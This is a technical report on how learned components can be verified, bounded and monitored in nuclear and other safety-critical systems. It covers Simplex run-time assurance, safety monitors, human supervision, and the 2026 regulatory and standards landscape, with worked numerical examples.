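Engineers can check every case if a network has few enough inputs. Suppose a network calculates a trip signal from pressure, coolant temperature and steam flow, and the software rounds each reading to one of 1,000 values. A computer that runs the network a million times a second can go through all one billion combinations in 17 minutes. With twelve readings there would be 10³⁶ combinations, and the same computer would need about 3 × 10²² years.

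Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. Engineers can check every entry for any type of network, and if they do so on the same kind of processor that they install, the results already include the rounding errors. They do not need to assume anything about the network's behavior between the tested points, because it never receives an input there. The objection to testing the flow estimator, with its forty readings, therefore does not apply here.

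Engineers still need the right answer for each entry. For ACAS Xu, the original table provided it. For a trip, it might come from a slow but trusted physical calculation that the faster network replaces. Networks are therefore easiest to qualify when they imitate something engineers already know how to calculate, and hardest to qualify when nobody can calculate the answer, which is where learning is most useful.

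A reactor trip is also a simpler task than avoiding an aircraft. Once the breakers open, the rods fall, and later outputs from the network cannot withdraw them. An engineer who proves that the network outputs a trip signal at every listed combination of low pressure and high temperature has covered most of what the network must do. The engineer must still show that the sensors report those combinations in time during a real accident. This depends on the transmitters and the plant, which engineers can analyse by ordinary methods.

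A complete check can also supply the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires. If engineers have compared all billion entries with a trusted calculation, they have a reason to be, say, 90% confident that the network contains no dangerous error. The calculation could still be wrong, or the list of conditions it covers could be incomplete. Engineers could then test both by running a few thousand accidents on a simulator that the developers did not use for training.

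## Can a simpler verified system contain a learned component?

Engineers can check a small network completely if it has only a few rounded inputs. Most proposed learned components are much larger, so their developers have to accept that the component will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to cope. Adelard sets out three claims that could justify such a system:

- Every possible output of the component is harmless.
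- Some outputs could cause harm, but another part of the system, or a person, prevents it.
- Some risk remains, but the component removes a larger one.

A single system may need different safety claims for different hazards. These claims can depend less on the learned component's own reliability, which nuclear engineers have good reason to want. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) writes that AI developers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Bye suggests that a plant could still use AI if the safety claim rests on conventional systems that run in parallel with it.

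### Limits that make every output harmless

Bye describes a learned controller that kept the level of a tank steady in a chemical plant where a conventional controller could not. In a nuclear plant, Bye would first want to confine such a controller to a few inputs and outputs. Adelard lists several ways to limit a learned component's output. The component can be built to produce only certain values, conventional software can cap those values, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening too far.

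Suppose cooling water enters a heat exchanger at 20°C and carries away 5 megawatts of heat. The equipment is safe if the water leaves at less than 80°C. A learned controller adjusts a valve to save pumping energy, and mechanical stops keep the valve between 30% and 70% open, which gives a flow of 30 to 70 kilograms per second. Each kilogram of water absorbs 4.2 kilojoules per degree, so the outlet temperature is

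20 + 5,000 / (4.2 × flow).

This gives 37°C at the highest flow and 60°C at the lowest. No valve setting can overheat the equipment, and the engineer doesn't have to know why the network outputs a particular setting.

Suppose the controller also sets the pump speed, between 50% and 100% of normal, and the flow is proportional to both settings. With the valve half open, the slowest pump speed gives 25 kilograms per second and 68°C. If the controller sets both the valve and the pump to their minimums, the flow drops to 15 kilograms per second and the water leaves at 99°C. An engineer who varies one setting at a time would miss this. In steps of 1%, the two settings have 2,091 combinations, and a computer can check them all. Ten valves with 41 positions each would have about 10¹⁶ combinations, too many to check. The designer would then need a simpler rule, such as a conventional limiter that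 keeps the flow above 25 kilograms per second whatever the network outputs.

A change between two safe settings can be dangerous if it happens too fast. With the pump at full speed, the water in a 600-metre pipe might move at 3.5 metres per second when the valve at the end is 70% open and at 1.5 when it is 30% open. If the valve closed from 70% to 30% almost instantly, the sudden slowing of the water would raise the pressure by about 24 bar, which could burst a pipe built for 16. If the valve takes 20 seconds, the pressure rises by only about 1.2 bar. A slow valve motor can keep the valve from moving faster than this. The controller could still move the valve back and forth repeatedly, and the repeated heating and cooling could crack the metal, so the designer may also have to limit the number of movements per hour.

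The limits have to work in abnormal conditions too. If a fault raises the heat load to 8 megawatts, the lowest valve setting gives 84°C even at full pump speed, so the designer has to move the stop.

Whatever enforces the limits becomes part of the safety argument and needs qualification, as an isolation device does. Adelard also points out that harmless outputs are not enough to justify a learned component, because a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as harmless. Developers still have to show that the network does the job better than a conventional controller.

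Fixed limits on a learned component's output don't help if the same output is right in one situation and disastrous in another. For example, a network that controls a safety trip can output "trip" or output nothing. No output is correct almost all the time, so the designer can't forbid it, even though it is disastrous when a trip is needed.

### How Simplex decides when to take over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, makes the limits depend on the machine's state. An advanced controller, which nobody has to verify, normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified backup controller can take over at any time, and verified decision logic chooses between them. The backup is deliberately different from the advanced controller, unlike Ariane 5's second inertial unit, which was a copy of the first and failed in the same way. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture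 for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the idea to about twenty years earlier and predicts that it will become more important as controllers come to include machine learning.

The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision logic predicts the state that this command would produce by the next check.
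4. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching condition as a formula. In slightly different notation, let x be the present state, u_A the advanced controller's command and u_B the backup's. Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The command that reaches the machine is

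u = u_A if next(x, u_A) is in R, and u = u_B otherwise.

A state can satisfy every safety limit and still be unrecoverable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can stop it in time.

To see how a designer sets the switching point, suppose a learned driver steers a car towards a wall at speed v. The brakes slow the car at a rate b, so it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The decision logic runs every T seconds, and between checks the car could accelerate at a rate of up to a. If d is the distance to the wall, the learned driver may keep control only while

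d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b.

The first two terms give the farthest the car could travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. This version assumes the learned driver will give the worst command it could, instead of predicting the effect of its actual command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same technique in general terms, as shrinking the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one step.

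At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with b = 8, a = 3 and ten checks a second, the backup has to take control 27.8 metres from the wall, and braking alone accounts for 25 of those metres. With only one check a second, it would have to take control about 55 metres from the wall.

These figures assume a dry road. On a wet road, where b might be 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the decision logic still waits until 27.8 metres, the car hits the wall at about 13 metres per second, even though every component worked as specified. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model no longer holds if the real machine differs significantly from the model. The designers could assume that the road is always wet, but then the backup would brake 54 metres from every obstacle, even on dry days. They could also recalculate the recoverable set as conditions change. *Context-dependent Runtime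 Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a choice between calculating cautious sets in advance and calculating more exact ones during operation, which takes more computing power.

Simplex's safety proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against relying on the architecture without any confidence in the advanced controller.

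### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers use the term "run-time assurance" for Simplex and related designs. In some of these designs, the safety system slightly modifies a dangerous command instead of handing control to a backup.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the unverified controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed data on the aircraft's height and motion, and the manoeuvre that would save it, but not the reason for the dive.

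In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for using this approach in unmanned aircraft. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. Under the standard, a safety monitor supervises a "complex function", which could be a neural network. If the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching a limit, a switch passes control to a recovery function. For a small drone, this might be a parachute or a simple program that makes the drone climb and return home. Designers have to develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions as rigorously as the hazard requires, but they can rely on weaker evidence for the complex function.

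The approach depends heavily on the situation. A parachute, for example, may be an acceptable recovery over an empty field but not over a motorway.

### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

Adelard sorts monitors by what they check. An environment monitor checks whether the component is operating in the conditions its designers intended. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the component, and a behaviour monitor checks its outputs.

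An environment monitor for the water-level network could check in one line of code that the pressure is between 10 and 75 bar. But this network fails when the pressure falls quickly within that range, and a simple check covers that condition only if somebody has already thought of it. Images are even harder to check. Designers might intend a camera system for clear daylight, but no single measurement can establish whether an image meets that condition.

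Developers therefore often train the monitor too, so that it learns to reject inputs unlike the training data. Engineers then have the same difficulty listing the inputs on which the monitor fails. According to earlier research cited in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), unfamiliarity is also at best a rough guide to error, because a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

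A health monitor is even less independent of the component, because it often relies on a confidence score that the network itself produces. Whatever makes the network overestimate the water level may also make the score high. Adelard advises engineers not to treat such scores as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations.

Dario and colleagues argue for combining several kinds of monitor, and illustrate this with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor can check the operating conditions, another can check for images unlike the training data, and a third can check for odd behaviour inside the network or in its outputs. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measures for judging whether a monitor is worth having, including residual hazard (the danger that remains compared with an ideal model) and availability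 cost (the useful performance lost through the monitor's interventions).

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that rejects every input makes any network safe. The network then does nothing useful, so reporting the hazard alone would be misleading.

Behaviour monitors are more likely to work when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A program that proposes arrangements of fuel in a reactor could be wrong 99 times in 100 and still be valuable if a trusted physics calculation rejects the bad arrangements before anyone uses them. For the water-level network, a monitor could compare the water flowing into the vessel with the steam and water leaving it. If much more is leaving, the level should be falling, so a steady estimate of 340 centimetres is suspect. This check relies on flow measurements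 rather than on the level instruments that mislead the network.

The monitor should also look for danger to the whole system, which is different from an error in the component. A car's network may mistake a bicycle for a motorcycle without consequence, or identify it correctly when the car is already too close to stop. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing methods for looking for wrong predictions instead of violations of the system's safety requirements.

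### When the controller and the monitor fail together

An unsafe output causes harm only if the monitor misses it, so the probability of a hazard is

P(unsafe output) × P(monitor misses it, given that the output is unsafe).

Suppose the controller gives an unsafe output on 1 demand in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 unsafe output in 1,000. A hazard then occurs on 1 demand in a million. If the two share a camera, the same conditions can make both fail, which might raise the monitor's miss rate to 1 in 5. The hazard would then occur on 1 demand in 5,000, which is 200 times as often.

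| Monitor's miss rate when the output is unsafe | Hazard probability per demand |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Separate tests of the controller and the monitor can miss that the two fail together. Suppose low sun blinds their shared camera on 1 demand in 5,000, and both then fail. On the remaining demands, each fails independently about 4 times in 5,000. Testing each one alone will give a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a tester may multiply the two rates to get 1 in a million. The true rate of joint failure is just over 1 in 5,000, nearly all of it caused by low sun.

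Testers measure the conditional miss rate by collecting unsafe outputs and counting how many the monitor misses. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 unsafe outputs without a miss. If the controller is unsafe on 1 demand in 1,000, producing that many takes about 3 million demands. Testers can save time by inserting errors artificially, but those errors will occur in ordinary light, so the test won't show how the monitor performs in lighting that might make both it and the controller fail.

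*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains how the functional-safety standards would apply to a learned component with a monitor. Engineers must show that the two are sufficiently independent, and analyse both common causes and failures that spread from one to the other. They can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, but they must develop the monitor to the full safety integrity level that the component would have needed. A second neural network is therefore a poor choice of monitor, because it would be hard to develop to that level and its errors might correlate with the first network's.

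### Letting the monitor use the learned component's output

A strictly independent monitor can be very cautious because it has little information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the monitor some of the learned component's output under stated conditions.

The starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex. A learned system drives the car, while a conventional program searches for solid objects with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The program is certain to detect an object at distance x if its height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The designers use this rule to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an object, the conventional program brakes. But it cannot tell which lane an object is in, so it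 also brakes for harmless objects beside the car's path.

Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the safety program and the learned system. The safety program can send the learned system information about an object so that it can replan. The safety program then checks the new plan and brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. The learned system sends the safety program its estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety program brakes for an object in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores objects farther to the side.

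Bansal and colleagues allow the safety program to use a learned function only if that function and the learned obstacle detector don't depend on each other's output. They prove that the system's guarantee then holds when only obstacle detection fails. They forbid the safety program from using a function whose output goes to the obstacle detector, such as a step that cleans up the sensor data, because one error there could make both the detector and the safety program fail.

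The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs of each design in each situation. The learned system always failed to respond to the obstacle because they replayed commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
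| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety designs stopped the car for an obstacle in its lane, which ended the run. No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. In a separate simulator, the researchers tested the messages from the safety program to the planner, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its own lane. They have not yet tested both kinds of communication together in one driving system.

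The gain in completed routes is large, but ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety. A design that crashed on a quarter of such runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a crash. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the safety program's checks are sound, the sensors never fail and the obstacles do not move. The tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and assumed correct lane detection.

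The independence condition is the weakest point. In this experiment, lane detection and obstacle detection came from one end-to-end network with the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or a gap in the training data could affect both, even though lane detection may not use the obstacle detector's output. Under the researchers' own formula, lane errors would then affect the chance of an accident. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.1, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the safety program with probability 0.5. If both learned functions fail, the chance of an accident is 0.91 for the learned system alone, 0.1 for Perception Simplex and 0.505 for Synergistic Simplex.

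Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety in this case. With these invented but possible values, the added risk is not marginal, because the older design would have braked for the obstacle whichever lane it was in.

### Where containment is hard

A Simplex backup can stop a car, and a reactor protection system can drop the control rods, but the pumps that cool a shut-down core have to keep running. A backup for their controller therefore has to do the controller's job, perhaps for days. Adelard doubts that a conventional system could usually take over the work of an AI component, since if it could, the plant would probably have used it in the first place. Making the backup more capable also makes it harder to verify.

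A machine that is safe now can also be heading for trouble later. A drone that makes a long detour around every obstacle, for example, might not have enough battery left to reach land. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most run-time filters mainly address immediate hazards, such as colliding or leaving the road.

Time also limits what a backup can do. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within its braking limit. Even a perfect backup would have needed an earlier warning. The decision logic has to act while recovery is still possible, often before anyone can be sure that something is wrong.

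Acting early leads to false trips. A monitor that checks a machine ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day. If it raises a false alarm on one check in a million, it will average almost one false alarm a day. Designers could require three alarms in a row, but this delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

If the backup returns control to the learned controller as soon as the state is barely recoverable, the learned controller may steer straight back toward the boundary of the safe region, and the two can alternate many times a minute. To avoid this, designers can make the backup hold control until the machine is well inside the safe region. Every takeover is also a demand on the backup, so frequent takeovers raise the risk even if the backup is as reliable as before.

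Some tasks have no simple test of correctness. A behaviour monitor can check that a diagnosis names a real component, but not that the component caused the fault. For fully autonomous systems, Adelard expects that monitors will only be able to react when the plant enters an unsafe state. It recommends that researchers first develop assurance methods for components with limited control.

### The human supervisor as monitor

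When no conventional backup can take over, Adelard expects the learned component to hand control to a person. That person may have to approve each important decision, or only supervise and intervene when necessary. Adelard considers approval more realistic for nuclear uses, although it does not suit systems that must decide quickly.

The formula for the controller and its monitor applies to people too. Suppose an operator catches nine out of ten obviously wrong outputs but no plausible ones, such as a steady water level of 340 centimetres when the true level is 250. If 30% of the unsafe outputs are plausible, the operator misses

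0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 37%

of them. A component that is unsafe on 1 demand in 1,000 then causes a hazard on about 1 in 2,700. Better training might help with the obvious errors, but the operator needs independent information, such as a separate level instrument, to catch the plausible ones.

The handover between machine and operator can itself be dangerous. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) used system-theoretic process analysis to identify ways it can go wrong. The machine may signal for help too late. The operator may take over without understanding the state of the plant, or return control before the conditions that required the takeover have cleared. They cite a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, in which the transfer of control-rod movement from automatic to manual was incomplete and the reactor's power rose excessively within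 about 40 seconds. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, 20 to understand it and 15 to act, the response takes 45 seconds, which is too long. The event did not involve AI, but a learned controller could require an equally quick takeover while giving the operator less explanation of what it had been doing.

Bye questions whether people can intervene well after long periods of only watching, and whether new operators who have never done the work themselves will learn how. Adelard says operators should be able to do the task by hand or with conventional tools. This may conflict with the reason for buying the system, since some companies will want AI so they can employ fewer or less experienced people.

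Human supervision is more credible when the operator has plenty of time and other sources of information. An engineer who reviews a learned system's maintenance recommendations over a week can order another inspection. A learned component can also check the operator, giving a warning when its output conflicts with the operator's decision. Adelard thinks this could reduce mistakes in complex or monotonous work, provided that the operator makes the final decision and does not become less careful.

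### Accepting the remaining risk for a larger benefit

The remaining claim is that a learned component makes people safer overall, even though it will sometimes cause harm that nothing else prevents. British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Mascherona and colleagues explain that operators must keep taking measures until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The remaining risk must also be tolerable.

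The case is strongest where people now do dangerous work and the learned component can't do much damage. Suppose workers enter a contaminated building 200 times a year, and each entry carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident. That is an expected 0.002 deaths a year. If a learned robot did the work but got stuck on 1 mission in 100, workers would enter only twice a year to retrieve it, and expected deaths would fall a hundredfold, to 0.00002 a year. The robot wouldn't have to be especially reliable to achieve this, and testers would need only 299 successful missions to support the claim of 1 in 100. It would be hard to defend sending workers in for years while engineers tried to prove that the robot never fails.

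Even here, the analyst has to include the risk of recovering from failures. If retrieving a stuck robot is 50 times as dangerous as an ordinary entry, the expected toll rises to 0.001 deaths a year, and half the benefit remains. Adelard warns that the claim may be infeasible if failures, or recovering from them, are far more hazardous than the original task.

Developers may also choose a comparison that favours the learned component. The robot looks much safer than sending in workers, but a robot that a person drives remotely might bring nearly the same benefit without a learned component. Adelard expects AI to be hard to justify where a conventional system can do the job adequately and reliably. It also doubts that a small improvement on some inputs could justify new failure modes that nobody can fully identify.

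The argument helps much less for a reactor trip. The conventional four-channel system fails on about 5 demands in 100,000, so a learned replacement could prevent at most those 5 failures. To show with 95% confidence that the replacement is no worse, testers would need to run it through about 60,000 realistic simulated accidents without a failure. Qualifying the network directly would require the same kind of evidence and raise the same doubts about the simulator. An additional learned trip that can't block the existing channels would be easier to justify, but its false shutdowns would count against it.

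The people who benefit may not be the ones at risk. Replacing workers in a radioactive area protects them, but an error that releases radioactive material could harm nearby residents. Comparing expected deaths combines the two groups, and a regulator may reasonably refuse to expose the residents to a new risk even if the total falls.

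## What do regulators and standards allow in 2026?

A neural network that a company may run in a driverless taxi could be almost impossible to license in a reactor trip system, because the hazards and the rules differ. We can compare the industries by what a learned component may do in each one and what evidence a regulator or assessor wants before allowing it.

Very little of what has been published on AI in safety systems is binding. A plant operator must obey a regulation such as General Design Criterion 22. Guidance and voluntary standards usually describe one acceptable way to comply, and an applicant may argue for another. Research that a regulator commissions reflects its authors' opinions, and a proposal can change before anyone has to follow it.

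### The paper by three nuclear regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), is the closest thing to a common nuclear position on AI. The regulators state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. Each may still do its own assessment of an AI system that another has accepted, and refuse it.

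The regulators sort AI systems by how much the system decides for itself and by how much harm its failure could do:

| | A person decides, with help from the AI | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3 | Region 4 |
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1 | Region 2 |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether people have time to check the AI's output before it is used. In region 3, a language model might draft the maintenance procedure for a relief valve, and engineers would have weeks to check it. An error they miss could still disable the valve, so the regulators want a robust check of every output. They also warn of common-cause failure if several plants use the same system. In region 4, nobody can verify the output in time, so either the AI has to work or more robust equipment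 has to deal with its failure. The regulators' example is AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, which would include a learned trip.

Low-consequence systems can also affect safety. In one example, an AI system analyses maintenance data for the turbine, which has no safety function, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may shut down the reactor and place another demand on the protection system.

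CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also state that there is not yet a method for quantifying an AI component's failure probability. Taken literally, this is too strong, because testers can put an upper limit on a frozen network's failure probability if the test demands are realistic and independent. But for rare accidents, this argument usually fails because testers cannot show that the demands are realistic. The regulators also consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

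They conclude that the system's integrity may have to come from its architecture. Conventional equipment can limit the AI component's inputs and outputs, and if every output within the limits is safe, an unexpected failure may do no harm. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job and several independent layers of defence. For some uses, they expect the consequences of failure to be so high that AI would be "very challenging to justify". They do not ban these uses, and they acknowledge that better verification methods may appear.

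For evidence, the regulators suggest a gap analysis. An operator who wants an AI adviser in the control room would list the existing standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, identify where they don't fit a learned component, and find another way to control each remaining risk. The regulators do not expect agreed nuclear standards for AI in the near future.

### Four stages in the British route map

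Adelard's route map of March 2026 builds on the grid. ONR commissioned it but has not adopted it as policy. Its main proposal is an order in which the industry should deploy learned components:

| Stage | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The component performs no safety function and cannot interfere with one | Maintenance predictions, alarm sorting, a chat assistant |
| Safety-related, and the wider system can bound it | Guards and monitors can catch most failures | A controller behind hard limits; a learned trip with a conventional system or an operator as backup |
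| Some safety-related risk, and hard to bound | Monitors cannot fully check the behaviour, but failure is tolerable | A deep network whose decisions a decision tree can veto, in a plant that has a safe state |
| Constrained and safety-critical | Failure would significantly affect safety, but the use reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable | No example given |

For the lowest stage, Adelard wants the operator to show that the component cannot interfere with safety functions. At the next stage, the operator also needs evidence about the component itself, covering its training data, its known limitations and how much risk its monitors remove. False alarms also matter at this stage, because a learned trip that often shuts the plant down without cause would be useless even if it never missed an accident.

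The second stage includes a learned trip with an operator as the only backup, which seems too lenient for accidents that leave the operator little time to act. A conventional trip fits the stage's own condition better.

At the third stage, the monitor may itself be a learned component if it is simple enough for people to understand. A decision tree might qualify. For safety-critical uses, Adelard expects restrictions such as a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision, and a preference for explainable models over better-performing ones. It sees a risk that the restrictions will become so strict that a learned component has no advantage over a conventional one.

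Adelard's timetable allows one to two years for finding the gaps in current methods, one to five for the first low-integrity systems, and three to ten for critical systems such as those in control rooms. Adelard judges that the industry is still early in the first of these periods. It also wants a survey of what plant operators and suppliers intend to build, because the pace depends on how much they want to use the technology.

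### The Swedish review and the American position

In a December 2025 review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Håkansson and Blackett find no clear pathway for licensing AI, especially in safety-critical uses, and warn that this may hold back its deployment. They also describe a circular problem in the standards. Regulators have no agreed AI standard to cite, while IEC TR 63468, a technical report on AI for nuclear facilities, concentrates on uses unrelated to safety because nuclear regulators have not yet established a framework for safety-related ones. The authority notes that the review's conclusions are not necessarily its own.

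Håkansson and Blackett also cite an American survey of regulations and standards, which complains that researchers report impressive accuracy figures but nobody has decided what accuracy a nuclear system needs or how much explanation its users should get. Most published work on plant operation and maintenance relies on simulated data because real operating data is scarce. A regulator that set a required level of accuracy would therefore still have to decide whether to trust the simulations.

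In the United States, no special rule governs learned components. According to the NRC, a review that it completed in October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where more guidance might help. (The agency's web page now uses the term "super intelligence" for the whole subject, including ordinary machine learning and text analysis.)

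"Sufficient" here means that the NRC thinks its existing rules can handle an application, though an applicant may still find them hard to meet. An applicant proposing a learned trip would still have to satisfy the single-failure criterion, assess shared defects under Branch Technical Position 7-19, and put any commercial software through dedication. Each step would be harder because the network has no written specification.

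The NRC also uses machine learning itself. It is working with French and German organisations on tools that classify written reports of plant events, with experts making the final judgement. It has also funded research on using machine learning to plan inspections.

### What runs at nuclear plants now

The most visible uses at American plants involve documents. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search plant records. Engineers can catch a wrong answer from such a tool if they remember to check the original document.

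Learned components also monitor equipment. Håkansson and Blackett report that many American utilities collect sensor data to detect anomalies and predict wear, sometimes with machine learning. The Oskarshamn plant in Sweden uses a learned tool to find early signs of faults, and the other Swedish utilities have evaluated it. Its algorithms are proprietary and no published results are available, so outsiders cannot judge how well the tool works. In existing plants, data usually flows only from the equipment to the model, which suits a component with no safety credit.

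*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, as the first American reactor licensed to run with fully digital instrumentation and control. The team connected it to a digital twin, a set of models that follow the reactor in real time. The connection runs both ways, so the twin can send recommended actions back to the reactor. Some of its models are surrogates, which are fast learned approximations of slow physics calculations.

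In July 2026, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue announced that they had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a system that linked computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor. The system calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small changes in power, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand.

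The researchers began the trial with an automatic control loop, which the laboratory does not describe as learned. They then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error. The laboratory says this model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics, whereas Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as the simulator. Both accounts put a learned model in the later version of the loop, but neither makes clear whether it chose each rod movement or only helped a conventional controller to choose.

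Slides from Idaho National Laboratory (2026) in March already listed remote rod movement and two-way communication at PUR-1 as completed. That month, Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, presented a project to validate semi-autonomous control there, with AI trained on physics-based models and data from digital operation.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor's own safety systems stayed outside the loop and kept full control throughout. Curtiss-Wright, which supplied the control system, explains in *Digital Control System Purdue University* that the reactor trips automatically if certain parameters exceed their limits. The learned model was therefore like the unqualified pump controller described earlier. It could disturb the reactor, but only as much as one auxiliary rod can, and the safety case did not depend on it working. This argument holds only if the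 two-way link cannot affect the protection system, a condition that matters more in a reactor where both control and protection are digital.

The stakes were also low, because PUR-1 has a licensed power of 10 kilowatts, about the heat output of three or four electric kettles. A large power reactor produces roughly 300,000 times as much. The trial is good evidence that engineers can connect a learned model to a reactor's controls and keep protection separate, but it provides no evidence about a learned component in the trip system. The announcements also do not report how many hours the model ran or how it behaved when something went wrong. Theos and colleagues ask for accuracy above 90% in a nuclear digital twin, which may be enough for advice but is far below what a trip system needs.

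### Industrial functional safety

One of the tables of software techniques in IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning a program that reasons about faults while the system is running and decides how to respond. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest safety integrity level and marks it "not recommended" at the three higher ones. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor.

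This entry applies only to fault correction, although people sometimes read it as a ban on all machine learning. It does not cover a network that estimates a water level, for example. The rest of the standard is a larger obstacle to machine learning, because it assumes that developers can trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests.

ISO and IEC addressed this gap in ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but contains no requirements. It sorts uses of AI into levels, which the report's earlier examples can illustrate:

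| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A water-level network in a trip channel |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network that checks the health of the transmitters |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the system; B1 if the finished function can make automatic decisions, B2 if it cannot | A code generator |
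| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A pump controller that can cause extra demands |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | An efficiency display behind a one-way link |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify the properties the component needs and find methods to show that it has them. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A network with three rounded inputs, which engineers can check completely against a trusted calculation, could reasonably be placed in Class I or II. A large network that interprets camera images may belong in Class III. In that case, developers would have no recognised way to justify using it at level A1.

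This scheme handles the pump controller better than a simple split between safety and non-safety equipment. A controller at level C gets no credit, but its developers still have to consider how often it will require the protection system to act.

A joint ISO and IEC committee has been turning this work into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements that a manufacturer may claim to meet, but no one can properly make that claim while the specification is a draft.

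Security agencies have given blunter advice about operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes such as pumps and power grids. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for this equipment, and that a person should stay responsible for those decisions. They also favour designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to it.

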